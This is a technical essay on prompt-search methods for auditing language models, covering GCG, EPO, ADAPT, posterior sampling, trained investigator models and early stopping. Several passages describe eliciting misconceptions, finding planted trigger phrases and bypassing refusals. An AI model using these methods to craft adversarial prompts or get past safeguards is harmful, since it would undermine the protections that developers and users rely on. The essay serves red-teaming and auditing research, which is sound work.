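Twelve-token pieces of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under this model, which is a perplexity of about 40. One standard deviation above the average cross-entropy is a perplexity of about 121, so the two prompts about startling are within the normal range. Changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the most likely next word and the prompt only slightly less fluent, probably because people say "your dog" more often than "your" followed by a wild animal. The more forceful prompts rely on "canine", which was allowed even though prompts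 containing "dog" were banned.

A frontier from a single run is not very reliable. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron with different random starts. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6 across runs. An auditor who ran the search once could wrongly conclude that no fluent prompt activates the neuron.

### Does the fluency score measure fluency?

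The main argument for the penalty is that a fluent input is more likely to turn up in use. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, describe the problem that many auditors care about, in which a model behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one that the auditor has to find. A string of gibberish is a poor candidate for that related context. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, say that such strings are also less useful for understanding what a network responds to.

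*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for searches of this kind and tests whether cross-entropy agrees with people's judgement of fluency. Five annotators rated 80 sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average ratings agreed strongly with negative cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the sample mixed sentences written by GPT-4o with the output of token-by-token searches, and almost any measure would tell most of those apart.

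*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of text, produced by models that had been pushed towards chosen topics, for example by altering their activations or fine-tuning them. A judge model rated the text's fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. Some of the text, such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", had a low perplexity because it was repetitive and so easy to predict. Other text had a high perplexity because it was original, including a line comparing rustling fabric to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

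The two results are compatible if cross-entropy can distinguish ordinary prose from gibberish but not from repetition. Graham and colleagues recognise this problem and count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. The lower limit excludes the most repetitive prompts. The upper limit looks lenient, since 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured, although they used another model and shorter texts.

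The choice of limit affects whether the search is worth running. Graham and colleagues looked for prompts that activate features inside a model, and within the range they allowed, EPO beat the strongest examples from ordinary text on about 95% of features. Thompson and colleagues set a stricter limit of 6 and used random directions in the model's activations as targets. Under that limit, scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better than EPO. The targets differ, so the limit may not fully explain the different results, but much of EPO's advantage seems to come from text that people rarely write.

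Still, fluent searches sometimes correct a mistaken idea about a model. Judging by examples from ordinary text, one feature studied by Graham and colleagues seemed to respond to recent celebrities. EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with mentions of famous people from the past, so that description was too narrow.

### Two ways to satisfy the penalty and learn nothing

Repetition lowers the average cross-entropy because a language model soon assigns high probability to repeated text. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average cross-entropy of 4 per token, or 40 in total. If the prompt contains the sentence five times and each later token adds only 0.1, the total rises to 44, but the average over fifty tokens falls to 0.88. By that measure, the prompt is far more fluent than a normal sentence. A penalty on the total would not reward lengthening the prompt this way, but at a fixed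 length it would still favour repeated words over new ones.

If the repeated text is the target output, repetition improves both terms of the search objective, because a model is likely to repeat a sentence that appears several times in its prompt. This is why Thompson and colleagues banned the target word. Macocco and colleagues found that the share of distinct words in a text correlated at 0.81 with rated fluency, so an auditor could use it as a simple check for repetition, though it would not catch a prompt that states the target once.

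A search can also exploit a word with two meanings. In *ContextBench*'s story task, the search rewrites one sentence in the middle of a short story to make the model more likely to end it with a different word. In one story, a hiker reaches a summit, and the target word is "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is the kind of answer the task is meant to elicit. In another, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the target word is "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence makes the word more likely without making the plan seem reckless.

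The penalty did not make that sentence readable, but a readable version would be no more informative. "The politician had just recovered from shingles" would fit the story and raise the probability of "rash" for the same irrelevant reason. An auditor who saw only the score and the fluent sentence might conclude that the model is biased against politicians who have been ill.

Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand to see how common such shortcuts are. EPO had inserted the target word itself in eight, exploited a double meaning in one, and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. Their example of a reversal is adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which changes the expected word from "secure" to "vulnerable". A filter can remove the target word, but listing every synonym and double meaning in advance is much harder.

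One argument is that shortcuts can be informative when the target is an internal feature. If a feature responds to a word's spelling in every context, a prompt that exploits the spelling shows what the feature detects. The argument is weaker when the target is an output. For example, a prompt that relies on the link between shingles and rashes tells an auditor little about a particular model, because any competent language model will make that link.

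### When the penalty hinders the search

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tests the penalty most directly. It searches for a prompt that activates a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder as strongly as possible. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a mixture of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as text about magnets.

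Cardoso and colleagues thought a fluency penalty might keep the search out of dead ends or make the results easier to interpret. To test the first idea, they ran GCG on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, mostly difficult ones, with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to weaker activations across the whole set, so the penalty made the search worse.

Thompson and colleagues describe a mechanism that would explain this. Suppose the prompt needs a word made of two tokens. Inserting either token alone produces a broken word, which reduces fluency and may not raise the score. Inserting both would improve fluency and the score, but a search that changes one token at a time has to produce the broken word first, and the penalty makes that step less likely.

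To test the second possibility, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features. For each feature, they saw an explanation, some text that activates it, and, in random order, prompts from plain GCG, GCG with $\lambda = 1$, and the new method, ADAPT. They rated how clearly each prompt showed the feature's pattern from 1 to 5. The ratings for GCG with and without the penalty did not differ significantly and had almost the same distribution.

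Prompts tended to be clearer when the search was more successful. For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and raters could interpret most prompts that produced a higher activation than the strongest example from ordinary text. On these targets, an unclear prompt was often a sign that the search hadn't reached a high activation.

Unlike most auditors, the raters in this experiment knew what each feature was supposed to detect. The ratings also cover only one penalty weight, 1, which may have been too small. Most of the 60 features came from the model's last layers, where activations tend to be largest, and a penalty with that weight counts for less against a large activation. The results are evidence against a mild penalty on this kind of target, but they don't show how a heavier one would affect the ratings.

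### Better proposals instead of a penalty

GCG's gradient is a poor guide to which token swaps will improve a prompt, although it occasionally finds a very good one. Cardoso and colleagues took saved prompts from earlier runs and tried new swaps on them, choosing from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. A token near the bottom of that list was nearly as likely to help as one near the top, but the largest improvements were concentrated at the top.

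They also tried tokens to which the model gave a high probability at each position. Many of these improved the prompt even though the gradient had ranked them low. The tokens that the gradient underrated most were mostly punctuation and formatting.

GCG's results also depended on where the search started. On difficult features, it reached a higher activation from text the model had written than from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even when runs shared a starting point, their final activations typically differed by a fifth of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.

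ADAPT addresses these problems by changing which prompts the search tries. It starts with several separate beam searches, then alternates at random between GCG's swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps the groups of candidates separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but its weight rises only late in the run, and prompts below a set cross-entropy are exempt. ADAPT found stronger activations than GCG on 70% of 486 features and stronger ones than EPO on 79%, and the raters found its prompts significantly clearer than GCG's.

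The ADAPT results don't show that a preference for natural text is useless. Much of ADAPT's preference comes from using a language model's predictions to choose starting prompts and propose swaps, and only a little comes from the penalty. The comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from favouring natural text in this way.

Graham and colleagues had some success with a similar idea. In one variant of EPO, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 steps. In another, a gap-filling model replaces the less important tokens every 15 steps and keeps the most important ones fixed. Both variants can change many tokens at once, which avoids the problem of the two-token word. On the story task, the GPT-4o variant beat plain EPO on 69% of stories. It inserted the target word in two of the 20 inspected stories, compared with eight for plain EPO. GPT-4o did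 even better when Graham and colleagues told it the target word and asked for a sentence, beating plain EPO on 87.5% of stories. An auditor may not need gradients if a writer can guess how to reach the target.

### Forcing an output and activating a feature

Cardoso and colleagues suggest why fluency might matter less in a search for a feature than in a search for an output. A model can produce the same output through several internal mechanisms, and a search for the output may find prompts that use any of them. A search for a feature specifies where in the network the prompt must have its effect, so every successful prompt activates the part the researcher wants to study, and there is less need for a fluency constraint to rule out irrelevant mechanisms. A more specific target also leaves fewer kinds of solution, which fits the view in *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026)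 that prompts are unreadable because prompt search is ill-posed.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because searching for an image that activates one neuron in an image network also has a specific target, yet still returns noise without a regularizer. Text may differ because a single token, unlike a single pixel, can mean something. A feature that responds to the word "magnet" will push even an unconstrained search towards "magnet" or a closely related word, which a person can pick out of the gibberish.

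A feature can also have more than one cause. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and their search found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates it too. Almost every prompt that produced an activation above 5 contained something like these phrases, but many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not represent what a neuron usually does. A fluency penalty doesn't correct for this, because it makes the text more ordinary without making the activation more typical.

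If the explanation were right, the penalty should also help when the target is an output, but so far it has mainly improved readability. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty to their search for garbled twins, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original prompt's replies less closely. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that a penalty made GCG's prompts more fluent but a worse fit to the data, and that GCG failed to name a hidden trait in any of the 20 runs, with or without the penalty. None of these experiments compared outputs and features using the same model, weights and raters, which would be the obvious test of the explanation.

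Researchers have begun to combine fluent search with internal targets. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports that the resulting natural-language prompts reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and worked much better than hand-written prompts. For an auditor, the difficulty is choosing the internal target. Graham and colleagues got much closer to one planted trigger by aiming at an internal direction instead of output tokens, but they needed examples of the trigger to find the direction.

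## What changes when prompts are sampled from a posterior?

A search with a fluency penalty returns the single best prompt it finds. But the penalty amounts to a prior, and a prior combined with the model's own probabilities gives every prompt a probability:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto P(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Statisticians call this distribution the posterior. If inputs follow the prior, it gives the probability that the input was $x$ given the output $y$. An auditor can search for its peak, which is the most probable prompt, or sample from it, drawing prompts in proportion to their probability. These methods can give very different results.

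### When the prior swamps the evidence

The table below compares three invented prompts, using natural logarithms.

| Prompt | Probability of target | Log-likelihood | Log-prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable string | 0.9 | −0.1 | −120 | −120.1 |
| Natural question | 0.02 | −3.9 | −40 | −43.9 |
| Generic prompt, such as "Tell me something" | $10^{-9}$ | −20.7 | −15 | −35.7 |

The unreadable string ranks first if we ignore the prior. Including the prior makes the natural question about $10^{33}$ times more probable than the string. But the generic prompt is about 3,600 times more probable than the question, even though it leads to the target only once in a billion tries, because it is 72 billion times more common under the prior.

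If people typed the generic prompt as often as the prior implies, it would produce more of the target outputs than the question does, but it tells the auditor almost nothing about what triggers the behaviour. The ranking also requires a very accurate prior. The generic prompt leads by 8.2, so if the question has ten tokens, an error of 0.82 per token in the question's log-prior would close the gap.

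Sampling gives a different result if the question has many paraphrases. Suppose 100,000 wordings score as well as this one. Together they would be about 28 times as probable as the generic prompt, so a sampler would usually return one of them. A search for the single most probable prompt would still return the generic prompt.

Neither approach shows how often the behaviour occurs. If an engineer made the museum's assistant a thousand times less likely to give the false closing day after every question, the posterior would stay exactly the same. The behaviour's frequency is $p(y)$, which drops out of the search, but a good sampler can help to estimate it. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the sampler returns $x$, and $q$ covers every prompt that can produce the target, then

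$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

This technique is called importance sampling. Dividing by $q(x)$ corrects for prompts that the sampler returns too often or too rarely. If $q$ were exactly the posterior, the ratio would equal $p(y)$ for every prompt, so one sample would be enough.

### Sampling by editing

Nobody can score every possible prompt, so Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It compares the posterior probabilities of only two prompts at a time, so the unknown $p(y)$ cancels out.

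At each step, their program, BayesPrompt, proposes an edit to the current question $x$. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2, and deletes one with probability 0.2. It picks the position at random and draws any new token from a language model's predictions for that position. It then accepts the edited question $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(y \mid x')\, p(x')\, Q(x \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)\, p(x)\, Q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

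where $Q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The $Q$ terms correct for edits that the program proposes more readily than their reverse. If they are equal, the program always accepts an edit that raises the posterior probability, and it accepts an edit that lowers its logarithm by 2 about 14% of the time. Accepting some worse questions lets the program leave dead ends. In the long run, it visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability.

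The program may have to run for a very long time, so its starting point matters. Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a public set of short factual questions and answers. They fine-tuned another copy on the same text with the order of the tokens reversed. Given an answer, this copy writes a question from last token to first, and the program starts from that question.

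In a test on 371 question–answer pairs, a judge model chose which method's question would most naturally lead to each answer. It chose BayesPrompt's question 329 times, a PEZ variant's 23 times, GCG's 13 times, and that of GCG with the prior added 6 times. Plain GCG's questions often made the answer more probable than the real question did, which may help indicate when a search should stop.

The benefit of sampling is smaller than the 329 wins suggest, because BayesPrompt started from a readable question produced by the reversed model, while the other methods started from random tokens. When GCG with the prior also started from that question, it came close to BayesPrompt on both fluency and the probability of the answer, though the judge didn't rank those prompts. The judge's instructions also named the four methods, so the ranking may not have been blind. Most of the improvement in readability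 seems to come from combining the prior with a good starting point.

It is also unclear how well the program samples. It accepts only about 2% of its edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that it starts in a good region, where most changes make the question worse, but a program stuck near its starting point would also reject most edits. They found that two ways of proposing tokens led to similar average scores, but both started from the reversed model's questions. A better test would start several runs for the same answer from unrelated questions and check whether the runs end up visiting the same questions. Tezoh and colleagues also kept only the last question from each run, so their results show little about the range of questions that lead to one answer, and learning that range is the main reason to sample.

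Some of the sampled questions led the model to a different answer from the target. One target was 1962, given as the year the Petrified Forest became a national park. The program returned "when did the first superamas song come out", which the model answered with 1987. In one group of nine published examples, none of the sampled questions produced the target. A prompt can have a high posterior probability without making the target the most likely reply, so these mismatches aren't necessarily errors. But they resemble the problem with the generic prompt. A bare year fits many questions, so the prior largely determines which one is sampled. The prior would have less influence if the target were longer or more distinctive.

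Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, describe a sampler getting stuck. They gave it the last line of Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought", in which the speaker lowers his head and thinks of home, and asked for the line before. The run started from the poem's opening line, about moonlight before the bed, and never found a better one. The correct line, in which the speaker raises his head to look at the moon, shares few words with the opening, so the sampler would have had to pass through several bad versions to reach it.

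Their remedy, parallel tempering, runs several copies at once and divides each copy's log-posterior by a different temperature. If the $Q$ terms are equal, a change that lowers the log-posterior by 10 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance at temperature 1 and about a 1 in 150 chance at temperature 2. The hotter copies can therefore cross regions of low posterior probability, and the program sometimes swaps prompts between copies. With nine copies, it found the correct line.

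BayesPO then reports the most probable prompt it has visited, so it uses a sampler to search for the posterior's peak. On 24 instruction-writing tasks with six examples each, this raised average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. On one task, the new prompt fitted the six examples much better than the old one, but accuracy on new cases fell from 81% to 49%. The new prompt apparently contained a rule about length that suited only those examples.

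### Training a model to write the prompts

Editing a prompt thousands of times for every target is slow. A reverse language model can write candidates directly, because it learns to predict each token from the tokens that come after it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T)$$

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) used a reverse model with 160 million parameters to guide a beam search. Their prompts made unwanted text more probable in a forward model of the same size than GCG's prompts did, and were also more likely to work on Llama 2.

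In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models with up to seven billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. Given a calculation that someone eats three eggs a day and therefore 21 a week, LEDOM wrote a question about a cat that loves eggs. Its training loss stayed higher than that of a forward model with the same design and data. In theory, the lowest possible loss over a whole text is the same in both directions, so the gap probably means that backward prediction is harder to learn.

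A reverse model trained on general text contains no information about the model under audit. Given "The museum is closed on Sundays.", it would write whatever usually precedes such a sentence, whether or not the audited model had a fault. So the auditor still has to run the reverse model's suggestions through the audited model.

Li and colleagues bring the audited model into the training itself. The published version of their paper describes investigator models as emulating the posterior over prompts. For an investigator $q(x \mid y)$, training tries to maximise

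$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(q) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which measures their variety. When both weights are 1, the whole expression equals

$$\log p(y) - d_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\big)$$

This quantity is highest when the investigator's prompts follow the posterior exactly. Without the entropy term, the investigator would do best by always writing the most probable prompt.

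In practice, Li and colleagues weakened the prior. For targets taken from web text, they set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. The ideal investigator would then sample prompts in proportion to $P(y \mid x)^{1.67}\, p(x)^{0.17}$. These exponents change the totals for the three prompts in the table to −20.2 for the unreadable string, −13.2 for the natural question and −37.0 for the generic prompt, so the question has the highest total. A weaker prior is less likely to outweigh the evidence, but the investigator's prompts no longer show which inputs are most likely to have produced the target.

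The training has three stages:

- **Supervised training.** The audited model, Llama-3.1 8B, continued a million passages of web text. A copy of it then learned to write each passage when given the continuation. Its prompts were on the right topic but often didn't make the target very probable.
- **Preference training.** The investigator wrote several prompts for each target. Training then made it favour those that gave the target a higher probability. In some runs, it learned to write little except instructions to repeat the target.
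- **Frank–Wolfe rounds.** Each new round penalised prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would often write. Its reward was $\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log q_{\text{prev}}(x \mid y)$, where $q_{\text{prev}}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. Once a round had learned to repeat the target, the next had to find another strategy.

Prompts written for a passage about the red panda show the effect. The passage starts mid-sentence, with "Long and 3-6 kg in weight". After preference training, the investigator wrote a prompt that already contained most of the passage. In a later round, it wrote an invented news report about red panda research that ended with "(2.5 ft.", so that "Long" followed naturally.

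Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 continuations the model had written. Scores closer to zero mean the prompts made the targets more probable.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| With preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All Frank–Wolfe rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

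Preference training produced better prompts on average but less than half the variety. The combined investigator did worse on average, but it tried more strategies, so its best prompt was better.

Investigators also searched for prompts that would make the model support common misconceptions. For each of 3,600 targets, an investigator wrote 25 prompts, and a judge model checked whether any of the replies supported the false claim. The success rate was 81.7% after supervised training, and the later stages raised it only slightly, to 83.7% after preference training and 85.2% for the combined investigator. Using 75 prompts from three rounds raised it to 93%.

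These figures don't measure how often the model misleads people, because a success required only one working prompt out of 25. Some successes depended on an odd context. One prompt read like the opening of a horror story, narrated by someone bitten by a vampire. The model continued in the same style, and this counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. A more informative success came from a question about how matadors provoke bulls. The model replied that the colour of the cape helps, which could mislead someone who wanted to know.

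Several of the same researchers later measured how reliably such prompts work. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour and found more than 1,300 patterns. When they ran the prompts many times, some produced the behaviour in 1% of replies and others almost always. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The rates estimate $P(y \mid x)$ for these prompts, but an auditor would also need to know how often users send anything like them.

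### How close do samples come to the posterior?

A readable prompt can still be a poor sample from the posterior, and the only direct check is to compare it with exact samples. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) obtained exact samples by drawing a billion replies from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and keeping those with uncommon features, such as a mention of goblins. The benchmark therefore tests methods for sampling replies rather than prompts. Xun and colleagues note that the same formula for the posterior covers prompts if a model that simulates users supplies the prior.

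They measured two kinds of error with the KL divergence. The divergence from the posterior to the sampler is large when the sampler misses replies that the posterior contains, and the reverse divergence is large when the sampler returns replies that the model would hardly ever give.

No method was accurate while using little compute. Choosing a good system prompt took little compute but improved little after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on exact samples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but it needs the samples the auditor hoped to avoid collecting. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier papers clearly beat fine-tuning. On one task, both divergences for a chosen system prompt were about 25, so a typical exact sample was about 70 billion times less probable under the sampler than under the posterior.

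Nando Tezoh and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compared their prompts with those from other methods rather than with exact samples. For a fairly common behaviour, an auditor could collect exact samples to compare against. The museum's auditor, for example, could run the assistant on 100,000 real questions and keep those that led to the false closing day. If the behaviour is too rare for this, the auditor can only test the sampler on more common behaviours and assume it works as well on the rare one.

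### Whose prior, and what it hides

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the distribution of inputs an explicit part of the problem. Prompt searches often use whichever prior is available. BayesPrompt used models that had learned what trivia questions look like. Li and colleagues used the audited model's probabilities as the prior in their objective, and trained their investigators on web text or chat logs. When they replaced real chat logs with synthetic conversations in tests on bypassing refusals, the resulting prompts worked just as well on the model used in training, but less often on other models.

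For the museum, a prior fitted to last month's questions would be better than any of these, but it would assign very little probability to inputs that nobody sent last month. These include some dangerous inputs, such as trigger phrases. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in $10^{12}$ and always produces the target, while ordinary inputs together produce the target once in $10^{9}$. The trigger then accounts for about a thousandth of the posterior, so even a perfect sampler would return it only about once in a thousand samples.

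The auditor can improve these odds by choosing a target that is almost impossible without the trigger. If ordinary inputs produced the target only once in $10^{15}$, the trigger would account for 99.9% of the posterior. A real sampler may still never find the trigger. BayesPrompt starts from a plausible question and inserts tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so it would rarely propose a trigger made of odd tokens.

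An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a prompt can be dangerous even if ordinary users would almost never type it. To look for such prompts, the auditor needs a separate search whose prior is either based on what attackers send or very weak. It also helps to report the likelihood $P(y \mid x)$ and the prior $p(x)$ separately for every prompt found. The likelihood depends only on the audited model, so someone who expects different users can replace the prior and rank the prompts again without repeating the search.

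## Can stopping the search early act as a regularizer?

Early stopping ends the search before it fits the target as closely as it could, without changing the objective as penalties and priors do. In linear inverse problems, this has nearly the same effect as Tikhonov's penalty. The argument that it works similarly in prompt searches rests mostly on analogy.

### How stopping works like a penalty

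Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the misfit between the predicted and actual measurements. From a starting guess, usually zero, it repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h A^\top (y - A x_k)$$

where $h$ is the step size. For one component with singular value $s$, this becomes $x_{k+1} = x_k + h s\,(y - s x_k)$. Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the naive answer $y/s$ by $1 - h s^2$, and after $k$ steps from zero the estimate is

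$$x_k = \big[1 - (1 - h s^2)^k\big] \cdot \frac{y}{s}$$

The bracket is a filter factor, like Tikhonov's $s^2/(s^2+a)$. It gets close to one within a few steps when the singular value $s$ is large and stays near zero for many steps when $s$ is small. Noise corrupts the components with small singular values most, so the iteration fits the least reliable components last.

In the earlier two-component example, the object is $(1, 0.2)$, the singular values are 1 and 0.05, and the noisy measurements are 1.05 and 0.06. With $h = 1$, the first component reaches 1.05 in one step and stays there, while the second slowly approaches its naive value of 1.2.

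| Step | Second component (true value 0.2) | Misfit | Distance from the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| 73 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 1000 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The misfit falls at every step, but the distance from the true object falls until step 73 and then rises. Mathematicians call this semiconvergence. Ziebell and colleagues explain it by splitting the error into an approximation error, which shrinks as the iteration proceeds, and an error from noise, which grows. At some point the noise error grows faster than the approximation error shrinks.

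At step 73 the filter factor for the second component is 0.17, the same as with the Tikhonov weight of 0.0125. When $s$ is small, $k$ steps have about the same effect as a weight of $1/(hk)$, which is 0.014 here. The number of steps is thus another way of setting the penalty, and it's just as hard to choose. Stopping at step 73, like using that Tikhonov weight, works only because the true value happens to be 0.2.

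### The discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle, a standard rule for early stopping, ends the iteration as soon as the misfit is no larger than the noise level. The true object's own misfit is exactly the noise, so an estimate that fits the measurements better than that must be fitting some of the noise.

In the example, an error of 0.05 in each measurement gives a noise level of 0.071. The misfit is 0.060 after one step, so the rule stops there, with a second component of 0.003. This is safe, since the result is much closer to the true object than the one at step 1000. But the rule stops too early because it depends only on the measurements, and leaving out the second component changes them by 0.01, much less than the noise.

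The rule does well in a more general sense, even when the iteration is random. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen measurement at each step. They proved that the average squared error when the rule stops is at most

$$C \, \rho^{2/(2r+1)} \, \delta^{4r/(2r+1)}$$

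Here $\delta$ is the noise level, $r$ describes how smooth the difference between the object and the starting point is, $\rho$ limits the size of that difference, and $C$ depends mainly on the step size and the singular values. With $r = 1/4$, for example, cutting the noise to an eighth halves the bound on the typical error. Under some conditions on the singular values and the step size, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The threshold must be slightly above the noise level because the random choice of measurements keeps disturbing the misfit.

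The stopping rule requires the noise level but not the smoothness of the object. Jahn and colleagues cite an older result that, for worst-case noise, no rule that ignores the noise level is guaranteed to approach the true object as the noise shrinks. Some rules work without the noise level when the noise is random. An auditor who makes up a target output has no noise level to use.

### Untrained image networks

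The best-known recent use of early stopping is the deep image prior, which dates from 2018. It restores a single damaged image using a convolutional network that nobody has trained. The network receives a fixed random input $z$, and gradient descent adjusts its weights $\theta$ until its output, after passing through the forward mapping $A$, matches the damaged image $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \|A f_\theta(z) - y\|^2$$

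The method uses no other images, so its assumptions about natural images come from the network's structure and from stopping in time. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026) describes how the network usually reproduces coarse shapes first and fine detail, including the noise, later. It calls choosing the stopping point a major practical challenge.

Jahn and Jin (2024), in *Early Stopping of Untrained Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the discrepancy principle gives the best possible rate for two-layer networks of this kind. The proof works because gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network stays close to gradient descent on a linear problem. It requires a very large width, with a constant of $2^{35}$ in the formula, although much smaller networks behaved well in their experiments. Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of the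 Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, derived a stopping bound for training with momentum, also for networks with very many parameters.

The noise level is often unknown. *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (2021) monitors how much the output image varies over recent steps and stops when this variation is lowest, which is often near the point of lowest error. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* that the variation can reach its minimum much too soon on images with a lot of fine structure.

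Their alternative starts from an ideal case with two noisy copies of the same image $x$. The network fits the first copy, and the second serves only as a check. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the network's output at step $t$, $y_2$ is the second copy, $n$ is the number of pixels, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, then on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\|\hat{x}_t - y_2\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\|\hat{x}_t - x\|^2 + \sigma^2$$

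The last term is the same at every step, so the output closest to the second copy is also, on average, the one closest to the true image, and finding it doesn't require knowing $\sigma^2$. A real second copy is rarely available, so Huang and colleagues make substitutes, for instance by comparing one colour channel with another or by hiding about 2% of the pixels from the network.

On photographs of buildings with added noise, the variation-based rule stopped at images 2.75 decibels worse than the best one in the run, or nearly twice the squared error. The colour-channel rule stopped at images 0.18 decibels worse, or about 4% more squared error.

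### The starting prompt as a prior

Landweber iteration doesn't have to start from zero. If it starts from $x_0$ and $f_k$ is the filter factor after $k$ steps, then

$$x_k = (1 - f_k)\, x_0 + f_k \, \frac{y}{s}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the starting value and the naive answer. In the example, changing the second component's starting value from 0 to 1 changes its estimate at step 73 from 0.20 to 1.03, with the same measurements. The starting point acts as the prior's centre, and the number of steps determines how strongly the prior counts.

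When a singular value is zero, $f_k$ is zero at every step, so the component keeps its starting value. Jahn and colleagues state more generally that if some object fits the data exactly, the iteration converges to the exact fit nearest the starting point. Running the iteration longer therefore removes the starting point's influence only from the components that the data constrain.

None of these theorems covers prompts, so applying them to prompt search is an inference, but a reasonable one for GCG because each step changes at most one token. After three steps from a natural question of twenty tokens, at least seventeen of the original tokens remain in place. With a vocabulary of 32,000, about $4 \times 10^{16}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible twenty-token prompts are within three token changes of the question. A full run of 500 steps could replace every token 25 times, so nothing guarantees that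 any of the question survives.

In an invented run, the museum's auditor starts from "What time do you open this weekend?", which gives the false closing day a log-likelihood of −5.6. One swap produces "What time do you shut this weekend?" at −4.4, and a second produces "What time do you shut this Sunday?" at −3.4. After hundreds more swaps, the search reaches "notice}} Sundays shut =museum ofthe" at −0.2. If the auditor stops after two swaps, the result is a question that a visitor might well ask.

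The first swap could just as easily make the prompt unnatural. GCG keeps whichever tested swap lowers the loss most, and "What time do you }} this weekend?" is also one swap away from the starting prompt. Early stopping works for untrained image networks because they fit coarse, natural-looking structure before noise. Nobody has shown that GCG tends to make natural swaps first, and its rule for choosing swaps gives no reason to expect it.

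There is better evidence that the starting point matters. Melamed and colleagues used GCG to search for garbled strings that affect a model in the same way as natural prompts. For 90% of prompts, the result was closer in effect to the original when the search started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt than when it started from arbitrary tokens. In one case, the original asked for a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform. GPT-4's guess had a divergence of 15.9 from the original, and GCG reduced this to 1.6. The resulting string is mostly garbled but still contains "data model for a driver on a", which appears in both the guess and the original. The search seems to have kept the words that helped reproduce the original's effect and replaced the rest.

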